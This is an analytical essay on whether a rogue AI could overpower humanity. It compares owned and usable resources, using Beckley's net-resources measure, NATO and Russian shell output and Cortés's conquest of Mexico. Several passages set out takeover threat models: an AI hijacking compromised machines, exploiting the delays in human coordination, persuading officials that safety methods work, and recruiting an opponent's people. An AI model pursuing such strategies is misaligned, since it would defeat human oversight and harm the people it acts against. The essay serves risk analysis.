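# Nominal and mobilisable resources in comparing human and rogue-AI power

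## Total resources and usable resources

A rogue AI is an AI system, or many copies of one, that its developers and operators do not control and that pursues aims they did not authorise. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether a rogue AI could defeat humanity. A common argument that it could not is that people own nearly all the world's money, factories, weapons and compute (the computing hardware and running time needed to train and operate AI systems). An AI that had just escaped its developers' control would own almost nothing.

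Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, develops the point through chess. Two chess players start with equal pieces, so even a small edge in intelligence can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments, large corporations and other institutions that have no wish to give up their power. The review's historical evidence comes from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi helped to build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, and neither man came out of the war with much political power, because it took a government to enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the same book and adds that a superintelligence would face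 8.3 billion people and quite possibly billions of capable AI agents too, some of which might oppose it. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.)

The argument from ownership has considerable merit, but the wartime example supports a narrower claim. Roosevelt had an advantage over Fermi because he could order part of the American economy's resources into uranium plants. The size of that economy doesn't explain his advantage, since both men lived in it. So the argument needs a second premise, that the owners could use what they own against the AI in time. Likewise, the AI may command more than it owns if it can take over other people's machines.

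"Contest" here means any struggle in which a rogue AI tries to gain or keep power and people try to stop it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the narrower notion of a "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict", and allows the AI party to be anything from one superintelligent system to a swarm of identical agents or a coalition of different ones. A contest can involve the same range of opponents but does not have to be violent. It might consist of two weeks spent hunting copies of an AI across rented servers, which is too short a time for most of what people own to make any difference.

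### Why a side cannot use everything it holds

A side's nominal resources are everything it owns or counts as its own, such as GDP, computing power and population, whether or not it can use them in the contest. Its mobilisable resources are the part it can direct at a given contest while the contest lasts. A data centre full of payroll software and hospital records counts fully as a nominal resource, but it is mobilisable only to the extent that somebody can clear the machines, and has the right to, before the contest ends.

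The most familiar reason for the gap between total and usable resources is upkeep, the resources that a side must keep spending to feed, police, run and maintain itself. A household that earns £4,000 a month and spends £3,600 on rent, food and heating has £400 left for anything else, such as a lawsuit. States have upkeep too, and the political scientist Michael Beckley calls what remains after it "net resources". An AI also needs electricity and running time for its copies, and if it rents its servers, it needs an income to keep running. It may need less upkeep per unit of compute than humanity does, since it has no children or pensioners to support, though this is a guess.

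Resources can also sit idle because nobody has the authority to direct them, or because the people who share that authority cannot agree. Thirty flat-owners in one building may have ample savings between them to mend a leaking roof, yet leave it unrepaired for two winters because they cannot agree on how to split the bill. Coordination costs are the time, effort and lost options involved in getting separate parties to act together, and on the human side they would fall on a great many firms and governments. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in the AI industry's safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so people might spend the first days of a contest deciding whether it had begun.

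Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that copies of an AI may be able to share information and coordinate much more effectively than human groups. This is a conjecture, and it looks weakest for agents that come from different developers and pursue different aims. Carlsmith also allows that many power-seeking systems might compete with one another as well as with people.

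Resources can also become unusable because they depend on compromised systems. A compromised system is a computer, network or machine that its owner can no longer trust, because an opponent has entered it or may have done so. For example, if a thief gets into the email account where a woman's bank sends its security codes, she still has all her savings but cannot safely move them until she has another channel to the bank. Suspicion alone is enough to cause this, so the loss can spread well beyond the machines the opponent has actually entered.

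The same problem makes it harder to use other AIs to defend against a rogue one. Understanding AI's review argues that if one instance of a model goes rogue, people should be able to create other instances to help with the defence. The rogue would then have to be far smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI, which is much harder than being smarter than humans alone. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity would not know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them on its side. Kraus thinks that aligning AI systems (giving them aims compatible with people's) might be easier than the two believe, and that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Either way, the helpful AIs are a large resource that people can count on only as far as they have good reason to trust them. A rogue AI cannot fully rely on a stolen server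 either, since the defenders may have found it and may be watching the AI work.

Finally, a side may be able to use a resource immediately and with full authority, but only by harming itself. For example, Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many back-up copies that people could destroy them all only through an extreme "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. For an AI, the harm is usually exposure. Carlsmith notes that seeking power gets harder once people have detected the attempt and are trying to stop it, and that scientific development and manufacturing can require infrastructure that is difficult to hide. An AI that needs secrecy may therefore have to leave many of its resources unused.

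### A formula for usable resources

For the human side, most of this fits into one line:

*usable resources = holdings × share left after upkeep × share that the side can direct × share that does not depend on compromised systems*

Each share is a number between 0 and 1 and applies to what remains after the previous one. Harm to the user has no separate factor because a resource remains available to anyone willing to accept the harm. In practice, the directable share reflects some of this harm, since owners who expect to suffer it will refuse consent.

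The AI's account has an additional term:

*AI's usable resources = own holdings × share of them it can use + hijacked systems × share of them it can really use*

A hijacked system is a compromised system that the opponent can direct to its own ends. It no longer counts towards its owner's usable resources, but it may not add to the opponent's, because the opponent may not get useful work out of it. The machine may be too weak to run a large model, or its owner may unplug it within the hour. Carlsmith expects automated factories, drones and electrical grids to be much easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that requires human labour, so the share of hijacked systems that the AI can use should vary a good deal with the type of system. A system that is compromised but not hijacked reduces humans' usable resources without adding to anyone else's.

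**The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates.** Humans hold 100 units of compute and the AI holds 2. The AI hijacks 5 of the humans' units, leaving them with 95. Upkeep leaves 30% of those 95 units free. People can direct 20% of the free units, and half of the units they can direct do not depend on compromised systems. The AI can use 90% of its own 2 units and 40% of the 5 it hijacked.

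| | Humans | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the start | 100 | 2 |
| Compute after the hijacking | 95 | 2 of its own and 5 hijacked |
| Calculation | 95 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 | (2 × 0.9) + (5 × 0.4) |
| Usable compute | 2.85 | 3.8 |

A human lead of 50 to 1 has become a deficit of 0.75 to 1. But this result depends heavily on the share of their free compute that people can direct. If that share is 0.8 instead of 0.2, their usable total rises to 11.4 and they regain the lead, at 3 to 1. They would draw level at a share of about 0.27.

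Without the hijacking, humans would have had 3 usable units against the AI's 1.8. Losing five units reduces the humans' usable total by only 0.15, because they can mobilise only 3% of what they hold. The AI can mobilise 40% of the same five units, so it gains 2. These figures depend on the invented shares, but in general, the less a side can mobilise of what it holds, the less an intrusion hurts it directly, and the more misleading its own loss is as a measure of the damage.

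The example also favours the AI, because it applies three reductions to human compute and only a single mild one to the AI's own. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to assign a very high probability to any step of an argument, so adding steps generally lowers the final estimate. The same concern applies to these reductions. Applying three reductions to the AI's own holdings as well, each a factor of 0.9, leaves about 0.73 of them usable. If the AI can also use only 0.1 of the hijacked machines, it ends with just under 2 units, and humans lead by about 1.5 to 1 with no improvement in their own usable compute.

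### Where the formula can mislead

Multiplying the shares is reliable only if each is a share of what remained after the previous one. Someone applying the formula would more likely estimate all three as averages over everything humans own, and multiplying those averages assumes that the shares are independent, which they may not be. In the example, 28.5 units survive upkeep, and people can direct a fifth of these and trust half. With these same averages, humans have 5.7 usable units and a lead of 1.5 to 1 if the directable fifth falls wholly within the trustworthy half (military networks with no outside connection, say), but no usable units if it falls wholly within the other half.

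A fall in one share can also lower another. An AI inside a government's email and telephone systems leaves officials with less equipment they can trust. It also makes it harder for them to confer, and so to direct the equipment they can still trust.

Different kinds of resources also can't simply be added together. A tank division is of little use for finding copies of an AI's software. Goldstein gives several reasons why the relative strength of AIs and humans would be hard to measure. They might fight over information or large parts of the internet instead of territory, and biological or chemical weapons may not harm an opponent that runs on silicon. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and a score on an AI benchmark can't be converted into a probability of victory. One could apply the formula separately to compute, money and people, but a side often needs several of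 them together, and then the scarcest one limits how much it can use the others.

Such errors could matter before any fighting starts. Goldstein treats war as a failure of bargaining, because war destroys resources and so both sides would normally prefer some division of them to fighting, unless they disagree too much about who would win. A government that estimated its chances from its nominal totals might therefore refuse a settlement it should have accepted.

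The shares also depend on the contest and how long it lasts. In an afternoon, people may be able to redirect almost none of the world's compute, but over a year legislatures can pass laws and owners can change their minds. Carlsmith thinks a sufficiently frightening failure could bring globally coordinated responses that would seem out of the question in calmer times, such as large-scale bans on certain automated systems. In the example, such a response would raise the directable share from 0.2 towards 0.8.

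But the AI can use the year as well. It can buy, rent or hack into more compute and run more copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky has tried to estimate how many copies could run. RAND warns that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Whether delay favours people or the AI probably depends on how early people notice the risk.

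### GDP as a sign of approaching takeover

GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year, is a natural single measure of a side's nominal resources. Forecasters have also used its growth to mark the arrival of powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra defines "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano describes a "slow takeoff", a gradual rise in AI capability, roughly as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even if powerful AI is defined by growth, a takeover might not be visible in economic statistics.

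Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that faster economic growth might not coincide with the "point of no return", the day (more probably an extended period) when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks the point of no return is the event that matters. Both would be effects of new AI capabilities, each following after its own delay. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to arrive together, who would have to show that they need closely related capabilities and that the delays are similar.

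He then gives reasons why the point of no return could come first, some of which concern price. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people do them now. An AI political adviser can be expensive, and he imagines a single very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and directs a faction from behind the scenes. Such a system would barely register in GDP, but it could mobilise the faction's resources without owning any of them.

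Delay also matters. New products and robots need design, testing and factories, and they have to displace established competitors, whereas politics and war can move faster. An AI also might not need to conquer anything. If it can neutralise the people who would oppose it, it can then take as long as it needs. In 2020 Kokotajlo described that opposition as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". The AI would only have to help convince those in power that the existing safety methods worked, and plenty of respected people would presumably be telling them so already. This becomes harder as more people take the danger seriously, and Kraus thinks it quite possible that visible disruptions will alarm the public well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

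*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses how governments might limit growth by keeping AI from bringing innovation to fields such as housing and medicine, in which case very strong AI tools could exist without making everybody rich.

Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. On his reading of a long-run economic model, world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. A commenter on the essay's forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected that growth was already taking off by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would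 presumably speed up in a few places first, but he held that most of his points still hold with that measure. He also cautions against relying heavily on such historical analogies.

A harder objection is that AI could be economically useful in many more ways than it could bring about a point of no return, so some acceleration in growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that unusual growth would require AI to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, say 30 per cent, and that by then it might well have automated enough of them to make at least one kind of takeover possible. The 30 per cent is an illustration with no evidence behind it, and the exchange does not settle which would come first. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up. He claims only that GDP is a noisy guide, and thinks the market value of the leading AI companies would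 be a significantly better one.

All of this concerns timing, so GDP can still be a useful measure of strength in a long war. A government with several years to convert its factories and raise its taxes can turn a large output into a large army, unless its population consumes most of that output.

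## Net resources and the outcomes of wars between states

Nineteenth-century China used most of its output to keep several hundred million people alive. Britain had a smaller economy and less than a tenth as many people, yet it defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–42) and, with French help, in the Second (1856–60). Michael Beckley draws on cases like this in *The Power of Nations* (2018) to argue that the usual measures of power are misleading and that scholars should compare countries' net resources, meaning their assets minus their liabilities. He also tested whether net resources predict the winners of real disputes better than the usual totals do, which makes his the best-tested version of the distinction between nominal and mobilisable resources. However, his measure deals mainly with upkeep, which is only one reason a side cannot use everything it holds.

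### What the usual measures leave out

GDP includes the rice a farmer grows and eats. If a country's population doubles at the same average income, its GDP doubles too, even if the extra people consume everything they produce and the government has nothing more to spend on a war. Military spending records what a government pays rather than what it gets, so it is also an imperfect measure, though it seems closer than GDP. As Kitchen points out in *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026), cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption in procurement can all raise the figure without adding any capability, and the current budget leaves out weapons bought in earlier years.

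Scholars who want a broader measure often use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It is the average of a state's shares of six world totals:

*CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel output + energy use + military personnel + military spending) ÷ 6*

Each term is a share between 0 and 1. A state with 30 per cent of the world's people and zero on the other five terms would still score 0.05. Population enters the index directly in two terms, and a populous country will usually also have a larger army and burn more fuel. The index does not subtract the resources needed to support the population.

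Shaw notes in *The Topography of Geopolitics* that the Soviet Union overtook the United States on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in the late 1960s and was still ahead when it collapsed. China drew level with the United States in 2004, when few people would have called the two equally powerful. Beckley applies his own measure to China and the United States in *Unrivaled*. In *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, introduced by Layne, Emma Ashford, one of three reviewers, remarks that CINC measures military capability only if a big population and steel production win modern wars.

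### Output multiplied by output per head

The obvious remedy is a balance sheet for each country, with the costs of feeding, policing and defending its people on one side. Reardon (2019), in *Article Review 122- Reardon on Beckley*, explains that Beckley would prefer this but concedes that nobody has the data for enough countries and periods. So he uses a substitute that needs only two familiar figures, GDP and GDP per head, and multiplies them together. Total GDP stands for the scale of a country's resources. GDP per head stands for how efficiently it uses them and how much its people leave over. Since GDP per head is GDP divided by population, the measure can also be written like this:

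*GDP × GDP per head = GDP² ÷ population*

Of two countries with the same GDP, the one with half as many people scores twice as high.

Angus Maddison's widely used estimates of historical output illustrate this effect for Britain and China in 1870. The estimates are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| | China, 1870 | Britain, 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 358 million | 31 million |
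| GDP | $190 billion | $100 billion |
| GDP per head | $530 | $3,190 |
| GDP × GDP per head (China = 1) | 1 | 3.2 |

On GDP alone, China led Britain by 1.9 to 1 in 1870. Beckley's measure puts Britain ahead by about 3 to 1, and Reardon reads Beckley's own figures for that year the same way. This fits Britain's victories in the Opium Wars much better, although the second war had ended ten years earlier. China was also fighting the Taiping rebellion throughout that second war, so it could not have used its whole surplus against Britain.

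Subtracting upkeep directly gives a rough check on the substitute. Suppose that bare upkeep cost $400 per person per year, close to the subsistence level that economic historians often assume. China would have had about $47 billion left over and Britain about $88 billion, a British lead of 1.9 to 1. At $450 per person the lead is 3 to 1, and at $300 the two countries are almost level. Britain's surplus barely changes across these cases, but China's changes nearly threefold because it is the difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either has a large effect on it. The direction of Beckley's correction is therefore much more certain than its size.

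Beckley's substitute also magnifies errors in GDP, because it squares GDP. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians updated their methods, which raised the country's measured GDP by 89 per cent. Kitchen comments that no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful. On Beckley's measure it would have become about 3.6 times as powerful, since its population had not changed.

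Ashford accepts that the measure seems to perform better than GDP or CINC, but objects that it omits security costs, human capital and flows of investment. Two countries with the same output and population get the same score even if one has oceans on either side and the other has to guard a long border against hostile neighbours. A full balance sheet would still require judgement about which costs to include. Ashford criticises Beckley for counting internal security among China's costs but leaving the National Guard and a large fund for overseas wars out of America's.

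### How often net resources pick the winner

Beckley compared the measures in several famous rivalries, including Germany and Russia before the First World War, Japan and China, and the United States and the Soviet Union. Reardon finds these cases the most revealing part of the article. In the Cold War, for example, gross totals showed the Soviet Union growing ever stronger, while net resources showed a long decline. The Soviet government spent 2 to 3 per cent of GDP on military research, yet it trailed the United States by at least a generation in three-quarters of the twenty most important military technologies.

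Cases can be chosen to suit an argument, so the statistical test matters more. It covers about two hundred years of wars and disputes involving great powers, and draws on a dataset of militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. GDP multiplied by GDP per head predicted 70 per cent of the dispute outcomes, compared with 64 per cent each for GDP alone and CINC.

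Net resources correctly predict the outcomes of 70 in every hundred disputes, six more than gross totals do. If a coin toss would get 50 right, GDP already improves on chance by 14. Reardon calls the gain from using net resources important but modest, and too small to support Beckley's harsher remarks about gross indicators. Beckley also reran published studies with his measure in place of GDP or CINC, and most of them then fitted their data better.

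The way net resources are calculated helps explain why the gain over GDP is small. The two measures can rank a pair of countries differently only when the smaller economy leads in GDP per head by a larger factor than it trails in GDP. Britain easily met this condition against China in 1870, with six times the income per head and about half the GDP. When two countries have similar incomes per head, both measures rank them the same way. The whole improvement over GDP therefore comes from disputes between a large, poor country and a smaller, richer one. Reardon suspects that a few such countries, chiefly China and Russia, account for much of it, in which case GDP may be good enough for most other pairs.

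A wrong prediction does not always mean that the index has mismeasured a state's strength. Kitchen regards power as a probability of prevailing and warns against inferring it from results. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, but few people would say that it was less powerful than North Vietnam. If the stronger side wins only 80 percent of disputes, even a perfect index of strength would wrongly predict the other 20 percent. Some of the wrong predictions probably reflect will and skill, which Beckley's measure captures only to the extent that they correlate with income. In other cases, the stronger state may have cared less about the issue and conceded it.

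Net resources can also predict the winner correctly and still be a poor guide to how hard the contest will be. The United States had far greater net resources than Japan in the Second World War or the Soviet Union in the Cold War, yet both were formidable rivals. Shaw attributes this to how they mobilised their resources. Japan committed the whole nation to the war and accepted severe hardship at home. It also had to fight in only one part of the world, and Soviet conventional forces seriously threatened only western Europe, while the United States had commitments across the globe. Joshua Shifrinson, another contributor to Layne's roundtable, adds that Soviet GDP never exceeded 40 per cent of America's. He thinks there must be some threshold of resources above which a state can compete with the strongest one, and that Beckley does not say where it lies.

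Japan's case also shows that upkeep is partly a choice. A government willing to let its people go hungry can free resources that a gentler one would count as committed. Reardon gives North Korea as a present-day example and notes that a government that deprives its people too much risks its own stability.

### How states turn resources into military capability

RAND analysts examined this problem of conversion well before Beckley's article. In *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) designed a framework for the US Army's intelligence staff to use in studying possible rivals. They did so because some older indices had rated the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers, and then the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's forces proved useless in war.

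The framework separates a country's resources from its performance in using them. Resources include technology, enterprise, skilled people, capital and raw materials. Performance depends on the outside pressures a country faces, how well its government can draw resources out of society, and whether its leaders and institutions pursue wealth and power. The report takes an example from Amilcar Herrera, who studied science policy in Latin America. Three decades of foreign aid and expertise had done little to build modern scientific societies there, and Herrera traced such differences between countries to the kind of society their elites had in mind.

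Resources and performance together produce military capability, but the armed forces must still turn the money, recruits, bases and weapons they receive into units that can fight. Misguided doctrine or poor training can waste a generous budget. When Tellis and colleagues wrote, Israel and New Zealand both had modern economies and educated populations, and Israel's GDP was about twice New Zealand's. Their armed forces differed by much more than that, because Israel had hostile neighbours and no formal allies, while New Zealand was a remote island country allied with Australia and the United States.

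Tellis and colleagues cite research by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that found no systematic relationship between political centralisation and national power, even though a centralised government can give more orders. Britain and later the United States built immense military power with governments that had relatively weak control over society. A country does seem to need a government that is at least minimally effective. These findings suggest that a side can direct much of its resources through taxes, contracts and consent instead of orders.

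The framework assigns no weights to its many parts and gives no overall score, so nobody can check its success rate as Beckley checked that of his measure. It was designed for analysts who would study a few countries closely and supply their own weights. It explains the sources of power better than GDP multiplied by GDP per head does, but that cruder measure yields predictions that can be tested.

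### Artillery shells since 2022

Russia's war in Ukraine is a current example of a large gap between economic size and military production. In March 2024 CNN reported NATO intelligence estimates that Russia was making about 3 million artillery munitions a year. A senior European intelligence official told CNN that the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. In June 2025 Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said that Russia, with an economy one twenty-fifth the size of NATO's, was producing as much ammunition in three months as the whole alliance produced in a year. On Rutte's figures, Russia was making about a hundred times as much ammunition per unit of GDP as NATO.

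Upkeep cannot explain NATO's low shell production. NATO's members have roughly seven times Russia's population and much higher average incomes, so Beckley's measure raises their advantage from 25 to 1 to about 90 to 1. They had the resources but had directed very little of them at making shells. Russia was fighting a war and had turned its arms factories over to it, while NATO's members were not at war and most had let their shell production run down after the Cold War. Any increase had to pass through the budgets and procurement offices of 32 governments, and suppliers wanted firm orders before they built new production lines.

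By November 2025, more than three and a half years after the full-scale invasion, Rutte was saying that the allies had overtaken Russia in ammunition production. Their larger economy had begun to translate into higher output. These comparisons deserve some caution, because they rest on intelligence estimates that outsiders cannot check and Rutte was pressing his members to spend more. Shells are also only one kind of weapon, and the 25 to 1 ratio uses market exchange rates, which understate how much Russia can buy at home. Even so, no plausible correction brings the economic gap close to the production gap that Rutte described in June.

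### How much of this applies to a rogue AI

The case for subtracting upkeep is at least as strong for humanity as for nineteenth-century China. In a contest with a rogue AI, people would still need food, hospitals and electricity, and much of the world's economy would have to keep providing them. People could cut back, as Japan did, but only to a limited extent.

Beckley's formula, though, is unsuitable for measuring humanity as a whole. Britain and China in 1870, treated as a single country with a GDP of $290 billion and 389 million people, score about a third lower than Britain alone. This wrongly implies that Britain would have been weaker with China's whole economy on its side. The formula divides by total population, so adding a poor country can lower the result even when that country has a surplus. Subtracting upkeep directly avoids this problem. At $400 a head, the two countries' surpluses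 add up to about $134 billion. An estimate of what humanity could use against an AI would have to use this slower method.

The formula has almost no usable inputs for a rogue AI, which has no GDP in the ordinary sense and no citizens to feed. Counting its copies as a population would give odd results, because an AI that split the same hardware among twice as many copies would halve its score without losing anything. There is also no historical dataset on an AI's upkeep.

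The success rates don't transfer to a conflict with a rogue AI either. The side with the smaller GDP came out ahead in about 36 per cent of the disputes in the test, but that figure doesn't reflect how much larger the other side was, and a side that is fifty times larger presumably wins more often than one that is slightly larger. Many of the disputes also never went beyond threats or shows of force, and a government can back down from those and survive. The stakes in a struggle over who controls the future would be much higher, which might lead people to mobilise far more of their resources and the AI to take greater risks.

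Tellis and colleagues explicitly assume that countries will remain more important than individuals, transnational organisations and other non-state actors for order and government. They also treat the ability to fight sophisticated conventional wars as the most important sign of power. Either assumption could fail when the opponent is software. Mauro Gilli, the third reviewer in Layne's roundtable, similarly cautions about Beckley's forecasts that a technological revolution could make the current sources of wealth and power obsolete. If AI is such a revolution, two centuries of wars between states may be a poor guide even to the human side's strength.

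The distinction between having resources and converting them applies better to a conflict between humans and a rogue AI, and the difficulty of conversion limits both sides. Kitchen stresses that most resources convert only to a limited extent into other kinds of power, so people would struggle to use tanks or car factories against software. Stolen money and servers are of little use to the AI until it can turn them into something that affects the contest, such as a working factory or a group of people who will follow its instructions. The AI might do this faster than a government could, but that is a guess, and nothing in the record of wars between states supports it.

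Japan may be the most useful precedent. Like Japan, a rogue AI could devote nearly everything it had to one contest while its opponents had much else to attend to, and this could make it dangerous despite its small total resources. Japan still lost, after the United States had spent several years converting its economy to war production. Tellis and colleagues also allow that a country might gain dominance through a military innovation before it leads economically, but they think it would eventually need the economic lead to stay dominant. By the same reasoning, an AI that won an early advantage would then have to build an industrial base or take over someone else's before people could recover.

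All the indices credit a population to the government that rules it. This is usually accurate enough for wars between established states, but it can be badly wrong when an invader recruits the defender's subjects and neighbours, as Hernán Cortés did in Mexico.

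## The Spanish conquest of Mexico and the use of an opponent's population

Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 450 Spaniards. The Aztec empire lay inland, where the Mexica people of Tenochtitlan drew tribute and military service from several million subjects. Tenochtitlan, an island city on the site of present-day Mexico City, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. The empire began the war with thousands of times as many people as Cortés, but about 99% of the soldiers who besieged Tenochtitlan came from Mexico. The empire fell on 13 August 1521, when the crew of one of Cortés's ships captured the Mexica ruler, Cuauhtemoc, as he fled the city by canoe.

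### The numbers and how far to trust them

Nobody took a census of the empire. *Demographic Disaster in Mexico* tabulates historians' estimates for 1519, which range from Ángel Rosenblat's 4.5 million people to Cook and Borah's 18 to 30 million. Estimates for the Valley of Mexico alone, the core of the empire, are between 1 and 2.7 million. Storey (2012), in *Population Decline During and After Conquest*, gives 16 to 30 million for all of Mesoamerica. She calls the subject a "numbers game" because the only real evidence is the number and density of settlements that archaeologists have found.

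None of these areas matches the empire's borders. The wider ones include Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Mexica. Even an exact total for Mexico would therefore count enemy soldiers as the empire's own.

Figures for the besieging army also vary. The table compares those in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig, 2016), *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), and New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan*.

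| | Spaniards | Indigenous allies | Spanish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassig | about 600 | 60,000–75,000 | 0.8–1% |
| Kokotajlo | about 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | 0.5–1.2% |
| New World Encyclopedia | about 1,000–1,400 | 80,000 | 1.2–1.7% |

In a news report, Stevenson puts the Spanish force at 900. Hassig's figure of 600 covers only the Spaniards in the three land armies, and the crews of their 13 ships probably explain much of the difference.

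The figures for the allies and the defenders are less reliable. Kokotajlo gives the Aztecs between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. If the valley had a million people in 1519 and smallpox then killed 40 per cent of them, 300,000 warriors would be half the survivors, including children. Many of the written accounts also come from Spaniards with something to gain. Cortés had disobeyed his orders, and McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, describes his letters to the emperor Charles V as arguments for his own cause. According to an article from Oxford University Press, Spanish writers also blamed their indigenous allies for the brutality of the siege. Still, the Spaniards make up less than 2 per cent of the besiegers in every row of the table.

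### How Cortés acquired an army

Cortés first allied with the Totonacs, who lived on the coast. In August 1519 he marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 local warriors and 200 porters. The Tlaxcaltecs fought him for about three weeks in September. By the end, he had lost more than 45 Spaniards and almost run out of food. Hassig thinks that attrition alone would soon have destroyed him if they had kept attacking. Hassig has no doubt that the Tlaxcaltecs proposed the alliance that followed, though Cortés later claimed it as his own victory.

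The Tlaxcaltecs allied with the Spaniards because they were losing their war with the Mexica. Armies in central Mexico used similar weapons and tactics, so neither side could easily break the other's line. Spanish crossbows and guns had just broken the Tlaxcaltecs' line. If the Spaniards could open gaps in the Mexica line, Tlaxcala's much larger army could attack through them. In October Cortés massacred the king of Cholula and hundreds of his nobles, and Hassig suspects that he did so at Tlaxcala's prompting. The massacre tested Cortés's loyalty and brought Cholula, which had changed sides, back into its old alliance with Tlaxcala.

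Other groups had their own reasons to side with Cortés. According to World History Encyclopedia, many of the cities the Aztecs had subjugated were very willing to join the Spaniards. Ixtlilxochitl wanted the throne of Texcoco, the empire's second city, and marched with Cortés at the end of 1520. The reigning king fled, which left the Spaniards with a secure base on the lake around Tenochtitlan. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent histories, likewise finds that people joined complex alliances for self-serving reasons.

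Cortés also recruited men sent to capture him. In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with a force that the governor of Cuba had sent to bring Cortés back. Cortés defeated it with 266 men, more through bribes and treachery than fighting, and came away with about 1,300 men.

Recruiting an opponent's soldier changes the balance twice, because the opponent loses a soldier and the recruiter gains one. In an invented example, 100,000 defenders face 600 invaders. If 40,000 of the defenders stay at home, the rest still outnumber the invaders by 100 to 1. If those 40,000 join the invaders instead, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1.

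### Why the empire could not use what it had

The empire depended heavily on farming, and its biggest armies consisted mainly of commoners, who could leave the fields in large numbers only between the harvest and the spring, roughly from December to early April. Those were also the months with spare food and passable roads. Hassig points out that until the end of 1520 Cortés did all his serious fighting outside those months.

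The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan unopposed in November 1519 because its ruler, Moctezuma, decided to admit them. Farming does not explain the lack of resistance, since the city had enough elite warriors all year round to keep 300 men out. Kokotajlo reports that the idea that the Spaniards were gods, now a popular legend, did circulate for a while, but that on the modern consensus most Aztecs didn't take it seriously. He thinks it may have mattered more that Cortés claimed to represent a large state, since this could have won him an audience. If Moctezuma thought he was receiving an ambassador, he had little reason to call up an army. Kokotajlo later read a long nineteenth-century history of the conquest and recorded in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that the Aztecs had extremely good intelligence about Cortés from the time he arrived, but did not appreciate what cannon and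 cavalry could do until they had lost battles to them.

Six days after entering the city, Cortés seized Moctezuma, and he ruled through him for most of the next eight months. This in effect gave him control of the empire's chain of command, and as long as people obeyed it, their numbers did not threaten him. Then Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in charge while he dealt with Narváez, slaughtered thousands of unarmed people at a festival, and the city stopped obeying and revolted. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June 1520. They lost more than 860 men, and fewer than 500 escaped.

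The empire could evidently still fight, but its leaders now had trouble giving orders. Moctezuma and some 40 other kings and nobles were dead. Cuitlahuac succeeded Moctezuma but died after 80 days in a smallpox epidemic that had come with Narváez's expedition. Hassig estimates that the epidemic killed about 40 per cent of central Mexico's population within a year. The historian Francis Brooks has argued that the outbreak was mild, but McCaa went back to the Spanish and Nahuatl sources and found that Brooks had misread some of them. McCaa favours a death rate well above what Europeans were used to but below one half.

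Smallpox killed people on both sides, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcaltec ruler who had argued hardest for the alliance, but it did more political damage to the Mexica. A new Mexica ruler normally secured obedience by raiding subject towns, and McCaa notes that Cuauhtemoc, who followed Cuitlahuac, never had the chance to do so. Cortés reported that towns whose chiefs had died were asking him to appoint successors. His letters are self-serving, but if this is even partly true, the epidemic gave him authority over people he had never fought.

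### Kokotajlo's precedents argument

Kokotajlo treats Cortés as one of three precedents for a takeover by AI. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting, and ruled through him and later through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, only a moderate lead in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place, and members who are fighting one another. He explained in the discussion of the post that he was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined.

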